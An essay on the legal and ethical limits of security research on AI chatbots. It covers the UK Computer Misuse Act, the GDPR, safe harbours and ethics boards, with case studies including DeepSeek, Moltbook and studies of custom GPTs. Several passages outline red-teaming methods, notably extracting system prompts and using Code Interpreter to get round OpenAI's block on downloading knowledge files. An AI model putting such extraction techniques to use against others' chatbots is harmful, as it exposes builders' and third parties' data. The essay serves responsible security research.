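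These details come from unnamed sources, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the bill may differ. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*, an account of a House of Lords debate on another bill, still describes the National Security Bill as forthcoming. Progress could be slow. In July 2026 Paul Foster, who leads the National Crime Agency's cybercrime unit, said he expected court orders restricting suspected hackers, another part of the reform, in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*. Until Parliament passes the defence, researchers have to work under the 1990 Act as it stands.

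### When the tester becomes responsible for the data

Anti-hacking law mostly covers how a person gained access to a system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, regulates what happens to information about identifiable people, and it applies even if the researcher was fully authorized to use the chatbot.

The GDPR calls almost any handling of personal data "processing", including consulting, storing and erasing it. The person or organisation that decides why and how to process data is the controller and carries most of the legal duties. If the recruitment agency hires a tester and sets the terms, the agency normally remains the controller and the tester acts on its instructions under a contract. An independent tester has no such instructions. By deciding to keep the three rows as evidence, the tester decides why and how to process them, and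 so becomes the controller of that copy. The regulation exempts purely personal and household activity, but that exemption is unlikely to cover someone who intends to report or publish the results.

One can reasonably argue that a tester who asked about instructions, saw the rows by accident and closed the window never decided anything about them. The argument weakens with each further step, because taking a screenshot is a decision, and so is pasting the reply into another AI service, which also sends the candidates' details to another company.

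A controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent isn't available here, so most independent testers would rely on legitimate interests, which requires weighing the purpose of the processing against the rights of the people concerned. The preamble to the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest for public authorities, incident-response teams and providers of networks and security services, so a lone researcher has to argue by analogy. Legitimate interests isn't enough for health information and other data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, which need an additional ground. A tester who obtains a recruiter's note about a candidate's illness is therefore in a much worse legal position than one who obtains a phone number, and testers can't know in advance which of them a chatbot will return.

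Two principles then limit the copy. Under data minimisation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. For the leaked spreadsheet, that means one row with the name blacked out. Under storage limitation, the controller may keep data that identifies people for only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the researcher has to choose one and be able to justify it.

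These rules make some exceptions for research. A researcher may store data for longer, and may be excused from telling each person about the processing if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The right to have data erased may not apply if erasure would seriously damage the research, and national laws can limit other rights, such as the right to object. In return, the researcher has to use safeguards, for example replacing names with codes. The duty to minimise still applies, so the researcher may not collect data the research doesn't need.

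Whether a security test counts as scientific research depends on how the tester does it. The GDPR's preamble defines scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. An independent tester has a good case if they have a written question, a method and a plan to publish, but a poor one if they are trying prompts on random chatbots in the hope of a bounty.

The regulation applies to controllers established in the EU. It applies to those elsewhere mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so an American researcher who comes across a few European candidates' data in a single test may well not be covered. If the agency is European, it is covered, and it generally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify its data-protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The researcher's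 report should include what the researcher saw, what copies exist and whether anyone else has them, because the agency needs those facts to judge the risk.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under its Data Protection Act 2018, it is also a criminal offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the controller's consent, or to retain it afterwards without that consent. Someone who can show that the conduct was justified in the public interest has a defence. In the invented case, the agency is the controller, so a British tester could ask it for written permission to keep the rows until it has fixed the chatbot.

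### What a company can promise

Companies can't change these laws, but they can promise not to use them against researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* to accompany its older safe harbour for ordinary security research. The statement is worded as a company's promise to treat good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorised and to give it a limited exemption from terms of service that would interfere. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If somebody else sues, the company will, on request, make known that the research was in good faith.

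The definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's, with changes that suit AI. It covers an "unintended outcome" as well as flaws and vulnerabilities, so it includes cases where a model gives dangerous advice without a security flaw. It also omits the word "solely", so a researcher with a second motive, such as publishing a paper or earning a doctorate, has less to fear.

The statement's examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith include unnecessary exfiltration of sensitive data, meaning copying it out of the system. It doesn't define when exfiltration is necessary. A researcher could argue that copying one row is necessary as proof, and a company could answer that a description would have been enough. Under the statement, researchers should ask before doing anything doubtful, and a written answer would be more useful than either argument.

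The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and only research reported to it while the programme is active. HackerOne says explicitly that it cannot authorise research on third parties' AI systems and that third parties aren't bound. This limit is hard to apply to a custom GPT, because OpenAI and the agency might each say that their permission was needed. If OpenAI made this promise, it would plainly cover a tester who attacks their own custom GPT, and it might cover one who attacks the agency's. It would not cover logging in to the agency's calendar, which belongs to a different service, and it could not waive the candidates' rights over their own details.

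The AI companies' own rules on other people's data are stricter than HackerOne's wording. As of 2025, OpenAI's disclosure policy prohibited researchers from accessing, modifying or using data belonging to others. If a flaw exposed any, they had to stop, report it at once and delete all copies. Google told researchers to target only their own accounts and never to attempt to access anyone else's data. Microsoft's rules, the most explicit about method, encouraged researchers to create a few test accounts to show that one customer could reach another's data, but prohibited using those accounts to reach a real customer's data. Companies revise these rules often, so a researcher should save a dated copy of the version they relied on.

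All three companies therefore expected researchers to play both victim and attacker, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with llama.cpp. Testers who follow these rules don't need to work out the minimum amount of strangers' data to collect, because they may not collect any. They only need to know what to do if they collect some by accident. The rules are harder on studies of how many builders' chatbots leak, because those studies need other people's chatbots. A researcher who extracts even one line from each has gone further than the 2025 rules allowed.

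Some of this protection is recent. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which companies would protect good-faith research on AI safety as well as on conventional security, and several hundred people signed an accompanying open letter. Longpre and colleagues also wanted companies to let independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, so that a company's moderation team would not be the only judge of who was acting in good faith. HackerOne's statement provides most of the legal protection they asked for. An exemption from the terms of service should also mean that a company won't suspend a researcher for breaking them, but the statement doesn't promise this, and an automatic system may close an account before anyone reads the report.

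### What an ethics board reviews

Ethics boards grew out of medical and psychological research, and their rules still focus on the people being studied. In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research, defines a human subject as a living individual from whom a researcher obtains information through interaction, or about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information. Private information includes details that people gave for a specific purpose and reasonably expect will not become public, such as those in a job application.

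An ethics board can still classify a chatbot study as "not human subjects research", because it decides from the plan. If the plan is to send questions to public chatbots and record whether they reveal their instructions, the study appears to be about software, and the board has no reason to ask about spreadsheets. When the candidates' rows appear three weeks later, the study involves people, but nobody has reviewed it as human subjects research, and the researcher may still believe that the original decision applies.

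The builder's interests can go unexamined even when the plan is complete. A price list or a set of hidden instructions is information about a business, so copying it doesn't involve a human subject under the definition, no matter how much the leak hurts the firm. USENIX's required ethics appendix partly makes up for this, but authors submit it with the paper, usually after they have collected the data.

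An ethics board's decision can overlook a study's effects on people. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's ethics board had determined that this was not human research, but the volunteers saw themselves as unwitting participants who had lost working time to the experiment. In 2021 they blocked contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

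A researcher can explain in the ethics application how the team will respond if a chatbot reveals third-party data by accident. The plan should list the kinds of data that might appear, state that the team will stop when personal details do, and name the person who will decide what happens next. The board can then review the procedure in advance, so a later discovery doesn't take the study outside what the board approved.

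Ethics board approval still doesn't authorise access to anyone's system. A board has authority over its own institution's researchers. It can waive its own requirement to obtain consent, but it can't consent on behalf of OpenAI or the agency, and its waiver doesn't provide a legal basis under the GDPR. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran into this limit in 2025 after posting AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to test how persuasive the comments were. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its members did not know about the experiment. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules. Reddit still threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

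Ethics boards also can't help the many testers who don't belong to an institution with one. These testers can ask a colleague with no stake in the study to read the plan and raise objections, which will at least expose assumptions that a board would have questioned.

### Two cases where law and ethics disagree

In the summer of 2025, thousands of private ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. Their owners had created links to share them and ticked a box that made them discoverable, though many evidently hadn't understood what the box did. OpenAI withdrew the option. In August, 404 Media reported that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

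That was probably lawful in the United States. Anyone could open the pages, and in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) a federal appeals court found that collecting public web pages probably doesn't breach the anti-hacking Act. The collection is still doubtful, because a count and a small sample would probably have been enough, as they would have been for the role-play logs that Permiso kept. Once someone else has a full copy, a user who deletes the shared link also no longer controls what happens to the conversation. The best argument for the collection is that it let outsiders check how serious the exposure was after OpenAI had removed the evidence. That would justify keeping a sample for a while, but it is much harder to see how it justifies keeping 100,000 conversations.

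The Record's reporting on the British reform describes the reverse case. A researcher whose company works with the police had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation, and later raised this with a senior officer. The officer said not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account. Entering an attacker's systems to understand a campaign is standard practice in much of the industry, but it remains a crime in the United Kingdom.

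The same thing could easily happen in AI research. Dragos, for example, could not tell whose real prompts the thieves had taken from AI providers. A British researcher who found the thieves' server unprotected could find out by opening a few files, and could then warn the people in them. That would be hard to call wrong if the researcher read only enough to identify the victims, but it would be unauthorised access under the 1990 Act. The officer may well be right that nobody would prosecute, but researchers and industry groups answer that a business can't buy insurance or instruct its staff based on that assurance. The lawful course is to give the server's address to the police, who can get a warrant, but the victims then have to wait until the police act.

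## Proving a single flaw without reading user data

Permission to test a system doesn't settle how far into it a researcher may go. Most disclosure policies set that limit with a stop rule. Once a test confirms a flaw or turns up sensitive data, the researcher must stop, keep only what proves the flaw, and report it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* that federal agencies can copy into their own policies. Under the template, researchers who confirm a flaw or encounter sensitive data must stop testing, notify the agency immediately, and disclose the data to nobody else. They may use an exploit, a technique that takes advantage of a flaw, only as far as they need to confirm that the flaw exists, and not to copy out data or reach other systems.

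The template defines sensitive data to include personal and financial details and the proprietary information of "any party". This protects the recruitment agency as well as its candidates, even when the policy belongs to someone else. On a strict reading, a chatbot's hidden instructions are proprietary, so the test ends as soon as any of them leak.

Many organisations use similar wording. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of the US government's registry for .gov addresses repeats the template almost word for word. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, adds that testers should use only their own accounts or accounts whose holders have agreed.

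In July 2026 CISA and the US National Security Agency, with partners in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, advised companies on writing vulnerability disclosure policies. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) encourages companies to let researchers imitate real attackers, but to limit exploitation to the minimum that confirms the flaw. It lists copying, editing and deleting data among the acts a policy may prohibit. Under a policy with these limits, researchers could choose how to get in, but would have to stop once they had confirmed the flaw.

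The rule can be hard to apply because a tester and a company can disagree about when a test has confirmed a flaw.

### Steps of proof

Suppose a researcher finds a database on the internet that should require a password but doesn't. The researcher can collect evidence in steps, each more intrusive than the last.

| Step | What it adds to the evidence | Whose data the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| The server answers a request without a password | Outsiders can get in | Nobody's |
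| Names of tables or files | What the system probably holds | Usually nobody's, though a file name can contain a person's name |
| Counts | How many records are within reach | Nobody's, if the database does the counting |
| The tester's own record | Real data comes back, and the tester can check that it is correct | The tester's |
| One record about someone else, with identifying details blacked out | Strangers' records come back too | One person's |
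| A bulk copy | Almost nothing more about the flaw, though it may show how varied the data is | Everyone's |

The tester's own record is often the best evidence because, as with a canary, the tester already knows what should come back. Using two accounts makes the evidence stronger, as in the llama.cpp tests. This method isn't available when outsiders can't sign up, and a carelessly written request may also return other people's records.

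Blacking out a stranger's name hides it from the report's readers, but the tester has already seen it. Querying the database for a single harmless column, such as the record's date, is better because the tester never receives the name.

The order is less reliable for chatbots, which can invent a file name or return strangers' records in response to the first question, as the agency's did. The researcher then only has to decide what to put in the report. The question, the time, the spreadsheet's column headings and a statement that three rows appeared would be enough. The headings don't identify any candidate, and the agency can compare them with its own file.

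### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz checked which systems of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek were reachable from the internet. Within minutes its researchers found a database that accepted commands without a password. They listed its tables. One table, a log, held more than a million entries going back to 6 January, including chat histories in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

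Wiz believed that an attacker might also be able to fetch passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it. The researchers didn't test this and described it only as a possibility. They said they ran no intrusive queries "beyond enumeration", which means listing what a system contains. This restraint doesn't seem to have weakened the report. DeepSeek closed the database promptly, and Fortune (2025) covered the exposure the same week based on Wiz's description.

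However, the "enumeration" must have included looking at some entries, or at a sample on the screen. The researchers described the contents of two log columns called "string.values" and "_source", and neither name suggests chat histories. Wiz doesn't say how many entries they saw.

Looking at a few entries in DeepSeek's log was reasonable. Judging by the table's name alone, the log might have contained only error messages, and users have more reason to worry if it held conversations. But reading entries goes further than listing tables, and Wiz could have stated how many it viewed so that readers could judge that step.

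### 302.ai

In August 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, an AI aggregator like OpenRouter, had left a cloud storage folder open to the public. *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the folder held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, including nearly 9 terabytes of images, 7.7 of video and 5.6 of audio. It also held over 144,000 chat logs and more than 26,000 compressed archives of conversations.

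A tester can work out most of those figures without opening any files, because a storage service can list each file's name and size. The rest of the description required reading the files. Cybernews reported that some chat logs contained birth dates, contact details and home addresses. Some documents discussed language model research, while others looked like private papers that users wanted to analyse. Several logs came from a customer-support chatbot belonging to a well-known manufacturer of sex dolls.

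A list of files is very unlikely to reveal all this, so the researchers must have opened several. Cybernews doesn't say how many, or whether the team copied any. The details are consistent with either reading a few dozen files or searching the whole collection by computer.

Under the stop rule, Cybernews should have stopped reading at the first log containing a home address, because one such log is enough to prove that personal details are exposed. A random sample might have shown how common they were, but Cybernews reported no proportion, so the further reading produced only examples. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* repeated one of them, about a sex-doll manufacturer, as an embarrassing detail. Cybernews could have left out the product and still warned businesses that customer-support chats had leaked.

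The team also doesn't appear to have notified the company immediately. It found the folder on 2 August, contacted the company on 11 August and saw that the folder was closed on 8 September. Cybernews doesn't explain the nine-day delay before contact, though identifying the right person may account for some of it. Anyone else could have found the files in the meantime.

Academic researchers have copied far more data than Cybernews is known to have copied. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, searched open storage folders for leaked passwords and keys. They first used an index to get the names and sizes of roughly 15.3 million files in 1,600 folders without opening any of them. Some files had the same name and size, so to check for duplicates they downloaded the contents of 400 folders, a total of 2.8 million files and more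 than 7.5 terabytes. About 76% were unique.

Software compared the files, so probably no one read many of them. Even so, the team had copied whatever strangers kept in those folders to answer a side question about duplicates. Some storage services list a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, so the team might have been able to find duplicates without downloading the files. The search for keys was much better targeted, since it covered only files smaller than 100 megabytes, of ten types that programmers use for code and settings.

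### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, AI programs that act on a user's behalf. Its founder said AI had written all of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors in early 2026 and found a key to its database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key can safely be public if the database restricts who may read each row. Moltbook's did not, so the key gave anyone access to the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages.

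The commands that Wiz published show some of the data it accessed. One requested the names and keys of three agents, and another the email addresses and social media names of five owners. These commands are examples, so Wiz may have accessed more keys and addresses than that. Its researchers also examined the table of private messages, which held 4,060 conversations, and found that some contained working credentials for other services, or what looked like them, including OpenAI keys. Wiz doesn't say how many messages they read.

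Those are small numbers, but the researchers probably didn't need any strangers' records. Anyone could register an agent on Moltbook, so the researchers could have registered two and asked the database for those agents' keys without logging in. Getting the keys back would have shown that the protective rules were missing, and a count of rows would have shown how many other agents were at risk.

Wiz also used a count to show, without reading anyone's messages, that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. This finding drew the most attention, and Fortune (2026) suggested that it alone could deflate the excitement about the site.

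The private messages are a harder case, because reading them revealed that the leak exposed keys to accounts at other companies. The account owners needed to replace those keys, and Moltbook couldn't have known to tell them without that finding. But OpenAI keys follow a recognisable pattern, so the researchers could have queried the database for the number of messages containing one, without retrieving the messages.

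Wiz also tested whether outsiders could change the site, by replacing the title and text of a live post with a note about responsible disclosure. Moltbook then blocked such changes, so Wiz couldn't restore the original, and Moltbook's team deleted the post's content a few hours later. Wiz doesn't say whose post it was. If it belonged to a user, that user lost it in a test the researchers could have run on a post of their own. CISA's template tells researchers to make every effort to avoid manipulating data.

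The timeline shows a weakness in the stop rule. Wiz reported the exposed tables at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook's first fix came 83 minutes later. Wiz kept testing and found that outsiders could still edit posts and that another table exposed 29,631 email addresses. Moltbook had secured everything by 01:00 the next day. If the researchers had permanently stopped testing at 22:06, those holes might have stayed open. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had already found the underlying fault independently.

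The rule makes more sense if testers must stop exploiting a flaw once they have confirmed it, but may check the repair if the owner agrees. Wiz describes several rounds of work with Moltbook's team, which suggests that Moltbook had agreed, although Wiz doesn't quote an invitation.

Wiz says that it deleted all the data it accessed during the research and while checking the fixes. Outsiders can't verify this. Its article still shows one agent's record, with most of the key removed, and pictures of other results, so the statement must refer to the raw data.

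### When a company wants more proof

Researchers object that companies dismiss reports that prove too little. *Bug Bounty Hunting Leaked Credentials*, by Leon and Ayrey, describes staff who reject a report of a leaked key because the key is supposedly inactive or harmless, which can lower the researcher's standing on a bounty platform. Leon and Ayrey write for the key-scanning firm Truffle Security, so they have a commercial interest in the matter. But they also quote Chris Evans of HackerOne, who said that some customers had tried to penalise researchers for testing credentials, while others had rejected findings because researchers hadn't proved the impact.

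Payment can also push testers to open more user records. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* rates a flaw as critical if an attacker could use it to obtain sensitive details, such as passport numbers, from many of a product's users. A tester who wants the higher reward therefore has a reason to open a second stranger's record. But the same standard requires testers to stop as soon as they find such a flaw, so they have to show its reach with a count or a second account of their own.

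The evidence on how much proof companies need is mixed. DeepSeek and Moltbook both acted quickly on limited demonstrations. El Yadmani and colleagues reported 160 leaks to the folders' owners, and 95 (59%) were later fixed, but the study can't show whether fuller proof would have persuaded the other owners. Some may never have seen the message, and collecting more records wouldn't have changed that.

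One more step is justified when the company has said what it doubts and the step would settle that doubt. Even then, the researcher should first offer a test that exposes nobody. The recruitment agency could add an invented candidate to its spreadsheet and ask the researcher to retrieve that row. This would be better proof than a real candidate's row, because the agency would know the researcher couldn't have found the details anywhere else.

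A researcher may also have to open a file to find out whom to warn, because a storage folder doesn't always show its owner. The sensible choice is the file most likely to name an organisation and least likely to describe a person, such as a settings file. If a company refuses to look or doesn't answer, the researcher can take the report to a national coordinating body. CISA offers to act as an intermediary, and El Yadmani and colleagues worked with a response team when they sent their reports.

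### Trying a key to see whether it works

Credentials need separate treatment. Reading one reveals very little, but trying it, even just to see whether it works, is unauthorised use unless the account's owner or a disclosure policy allows it. Whether such brief use is legally punishable depends on the country and on any promise that covers the test. The ethical argument for checking is that it does very little harm and prevents many false alarms.

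*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for that argument. The researchers scanned about 10 million websites and found roughly 2 million strings that looked like keys to 14 services. Only 1,748 of them (0.09%) worked. Most of the rest came from a loose search pattern for GitHub keys, which also matches harmless identifiers. But even for OpenAI, whose keys are easy to recognise, only 181 of 1,037 worked, so without the check, more than four in five warnings about OpenAI keys would have been for dead ones.

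The team reviewed the software's checks beforehand to make sure they changed nothing. For Amazon's cloud, the check looks up which account a key belongs to. The researchers relied on the status code, which shows whether the service accepted the key, and did not inspect or store the rest of the reply. When they searched older copies of the websites, they kept only the first 15 characters of each key. Their warnings also showed only part of the key, which was sensible because they wrote to 9,746 addresses, including general inboxes that many employees might read. Owners removed about half of the exposed credentials within two weeks.

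Software that ignores a reply still receives it. The check for Stripe, a payments company, used the address that returns a list of charges, so a successful test may have sent customers' payment details to the researchers' machine before the software discarded them. A check that returns only the account's name would be preferable wherever a service offers one.

Demir and colleagues also tried the keys again every day for two weeks after the first warnings, to see whether owners had cancelled them. These checks helped the study more than the owners. They supported the finding that owners respond to warnings, which is useful to anyone planning similar work, but each one accessed an account without the owner's consent. Checking only at the start and end of the two weeks would have measured most of the effect.

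HackerOne sets a similar limit. Researchers may log in with a found credential if they log out immediately without using any function. This standard is optional and applies only to programmes that have adopted it. Owners can usually judge better than researchers what a key can do. However, some of the recipients whom Demir and colleagues contacted insisted that their keys were safe to publish, and several discovered in follow-up exchanges that the keys allowed more than they had intended. GitHub tells researchers to read its guidance on personal data before investigating found credentials, and its own security team determines the impact.

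Others have gone further. An author writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found keys on GitHub and used them to access a service at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to show how easy this was. The author took no data, but the account owners hadn't agreed to the access. A more extreme example is the 2016 Uber case, in which two people used an Amazon key to download the company's backups, asked for $100,000 and kept a copy after Uber told them to delete the data. Leon and Ayrey note that the two were convicted even though Uber had paid them through its bounty programme.

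The company that issued a key can check whether it is valid without entering anyone's account as an outsider. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* asks large platforms to open a dedicated channel where researchers can submit exposed keys for validation. Because it is nearly impossible to work out automatically which organisation a key belongs to, the Watchtower Project already uses a workaround. It places the leaked key in a private note on GitHub, whose automatic scanning can prompt the provider to cancel the key or warn its owner. However, a sudden cancellation could break a service that depends on the key.

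In a study of thousands of keys, one harmless check per key is defensible when the issuer offers no way to submit them. Checking one password found in one chatbot is much harder to defend, because the agency can test its own calendar password in seconds, and logging in to the website, unlike checking an Amazon key, would probably show the researcher the agency's appointments. The researcher should send the agency the first few characters of the password, explain where they appeared, and advise changing the password whether or not it still works.

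## Measuring leaks across custom chatbots built by other people

Testing the recruitment agency's chatbot can show that outsiders can get at one builder's files, but not how common such leaks are. OpenAI, other builders and the people named in those builders' files all have good reason to want to know. Finding out requires testing many chatbots that belong to other people, which puts far more third-party data within a researcher's reach than reporting a single flaw does.

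Several things encourage researchers to take that data. They have to check each reply in case the model invented it, and the obvious check is to obtain the file. Once a script has taken one file, taking the next requires almost no extra work. Big numbers also make a study look thorough. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the 651,022 custom GPTs they covered with the 216, 1,000 and 7,706 covered by three earlier studies.

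### From 651,022 records to 566 opened files

The study's largest count is of metadata records, which were collected in its least intrusive step. The GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue of custom GPTs, sends these records to a visitor's browser during a search. An automated tool gathered them on 17 July 2024 by searching for the 10,000 most common English words. Each record gave the number and type of a GPT's knowledge files. From these the team learned that 154,870 GPTs (23.79%) had knowledge files, about four each on average, and that most of the files were PDFs. They could learn this without sending a message to any of the chatbots.

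The team then opened conversations with 1,466 GPTs, drawn from the 1,000 most used and 500 chosen at random, and recorded the traffic between OpenAI's server and their own browser. They tested a sample because each of their four paid accounts could send only 40 messages every three hours, so testing every GPT would have taken four to six years. The traffic revealed the files' names and sizes, as well as the text of 55.3% of the files, regardless of which of two very different messages the team sent.

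A researcher who wanted only the names would therefore have received many of the documents too. They can still limit what stays on disk, for example with software that discards the text before saving the rest.

Next the team tested whether an outsider could download the original documents from 450 GPTs with knowledge files, which OpenAI normally blocks. They got round the block using Code Interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs and that builders can switch on or off. The method worked on 284 (95.95%) of the 296 GPTs with the tool on, and the team could obtain 1,177 of the 1,266 files those GPTs held. It worked on none of the 154 GPTs without the tool, so builders could respond immediately by switching it off.

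Two of the researchers went through 566 of the PDFs to estimate how many breached copyright. They judged 163 (28.8%) to be infringing because each contained an explicit notice forbidding copying. They classified 365 as legitimate and 38 as unknown. The infringing files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and internal training materials for certification exams costing more than $2,000.

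According to the paper's ethics statement, the institution's ethics board approved the research. The team kept the data on a server that only authorised researchers could access, and labelled it themselves so that nobody outside the team saw the files. They discarded personally identifiable information before storage and reported the flaws to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. The statement gives no date for deleting the files and doesn't mention telling the builders.

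The promise about personal information is the hardest to assess. Someone has to find a name in a PDF before removing it, and it is unclear from the statement whether a person or a program did this, or how well it worked. The two authors later read 566 PDFs, so the stored copies must have been fairly complete. If one GPT had held the agency's spreadsheet, it is unclear what would have been left of it after personal information was removed.

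### Checking a reply against the truth

Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, captured conversations with 1,142 popular GPTs that had knowledge files. They asked each chatbot for its files and counted a leak if the reply contained no refusal or denial. By that measure, one type of request exposed 5,306 files in 885 GPTs. The network traffic contained complete copies of only 3,645 files, from 618 GPTs. The team checked 20 GPTs by hand and found inconsistent results in some. One listed ten files when the traffic contained five. The other five may have been real files that the server didn't send or files that the chatbot invented, and the counting method doesn't distinguish between the two.

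Shen and colleagues handled this better. The file names in the traffic came from OpenAI's server, not the model, so the team could use them as the correct answers when checking the chatbots' replies. They measured an accuracy of 0.842 for GPTs with the code tool and 0.654 for those without. Some chatbots listed only part of their files, and others invented some. The check used only file names, so nobody had to open a document.

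The same team left out system prompts because they have no reference of this kind. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) did count them in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, and reported getting the system prompt from 210 of 216 GPTs (97.2%), with up to three attempts at each. They judged success by whether the reply contained the information they wanted, so an invented prompt could pass.

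Some attempts returned only the standard opening that OpenAI puts before a builder's instructions, and the team tried again until they had the rest. The opening alone is weak evidence, since it is the same for every GPT and a model might have learned it in training. But the opening followed by one sentence from the builder would have been enough to count a leak, and taking the full prompt made it no easier to tell whether the text was real.

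Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tried to validate their results by rebuilding some GPTs from the prompts and files they had extracted. They attacked the copies, and the output matched what they had put in. This shows that the attack returns text accurately, which they could have shown with prompts they had written themselves. It doesn't show that the original extraction was correct, because a copy built on an invented prompt would return that invented prompt.

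Researchers can easily check whether a leaked prompt is correct when they supplied the original. In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built their benchmark from 961 prompts that were public or already leaked by others, though reusing leaked prompts raises its own questions. They found that GPT-4 models often reworded a prompt instead of repeating it, so a study that accepted only exact matches would miss some leaks. A team can measure such errors on its own chatbots, or on published prompts as the PLEAK researchers did, and then collect only a short reply from each chatbot built by someone else.

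### How many chatbots a rate needs

For a random sample, the number of targets *n* needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *E*, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when the rate is one half. In that case 450 targets give a margin of ±0.046, which is how Shen and colleagues justified their sample. It is a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea what the rate will be. But the rate among GPTs with the code tool turned out to be about 0.96, where p(1 − p) is 0.0384 instead of 0.25. The same margin then needs about 70 targets:

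1.96² × 0.0384 / 0.046² ≈ 70

This formula uses the normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when only about three of the 70 targets would resist. The interval method that Ibrahim and colleagues used for llama.cpp is more reliable here. If 67 of 70 chatbots leaked, it would give a range of 88% to 99% for the true rate. For the 284 leaks in 296, the range is 93% to 98%. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but either result would give OpenAI the same reason to fix the flaw and builders the same reason to switch off the tool.

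The team couldn't have known the leak rate beforehand, so they would have needed a pilot. If they had tested 30 GPTs with the code tool on and 29 had leaked, the confidence interval for the leak rate would have run from 83% to 99%. Planning cautiously for 83%, they would have needed about 250 targets to reach a margin of error of ±4.6 percentage points. They might have needed far fewer if they had continued in batches and checked the margin after each.

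A pilot is useful only if the researchers draw it at random from the same list as the main study. They should fix the batch sizes and the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the figure looks convincing makes the interval misleading. If the pilot uses the final method, its 30 results also count towards the total. The pilot should include a few of the researchers' own chatbots holding known files, to confirm that a "yes" means a real file came back.

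Researchers should also ask how precise their estimate has to be. A margin of error of ten percentage points requires at most 96 chatbots, whatever the leak rate.

Researchers also have to decide how many files to take from each chatbot. Taking one file from each leaking GPT would have proved the leaks just as well, with 284 files instead of 1,177. The researchers may not have needed to keep any files, since a blocked download returns an error and a successful one starts to send the file. Software can record which happened and cancel the transfer.

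A much less intrusive study would have come close to the paper's headline estimate. The metadata showed that 83,208 GPTs had both knowledge files and the code tool. A test on the researchers' own GPT would have shown that this combination was dangerous, making 83,208 the upper limit on the number at risk from this flaw. The team multiplied that number by their 95.95% success rate and got 79,838, which is 4% lower. Nobody knew before the test that so few builders had working defences, and if half of them had, the true number would have been far below the upper limit. That is a good reason to test some strangers' chatbots, but a sample of 70 would have been enough to estimate how many had defences.

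Enlarging a biased sample also doesn't remove the bias. In the metadata, 54% of GPTs with knowledge files had the code tool, but in the sample of 450, 66% did. A random draw from the full list would be very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The sample may have come from the GPTs the team had already talked to, which were mostly popular ones. Builders of popular GPTs may take more or less care than others, so the margin of ±0.046 doesn't strictly apply to all 83,208.

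Yan and colleagues have a similar problem. They report that 46% of GPTs with knowledge files leaked complete files through network traffic, but their total of 1,331 includes 189 that they couldn't reach or that gave no valid response. Among the 1,142 they did test, the rate was 54%. That eight-point difference is larger than the margin of error for a random sample of 1,142, which would be about three points at most. Working out why chatbots were unreachable would have improved the estimate more than further downloads.

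### What only a reader could find out

Most of the findings in these studies didn't depend on what the files contained. Researchers can count leaking GPTs, available files and file types from metadata and a record of whether each target leaked. Wu and colleagues used the prompts they had extracted to find that 54% of top-ranked GPTs relied only on OpenAI's built-in tools and that 5% had knowledge files. The metadata collected in 2024 already listed each GPT's tools and files, so if the store still exposed those lists in 2025, the team could have got the same breakdown without extracting any prompts.

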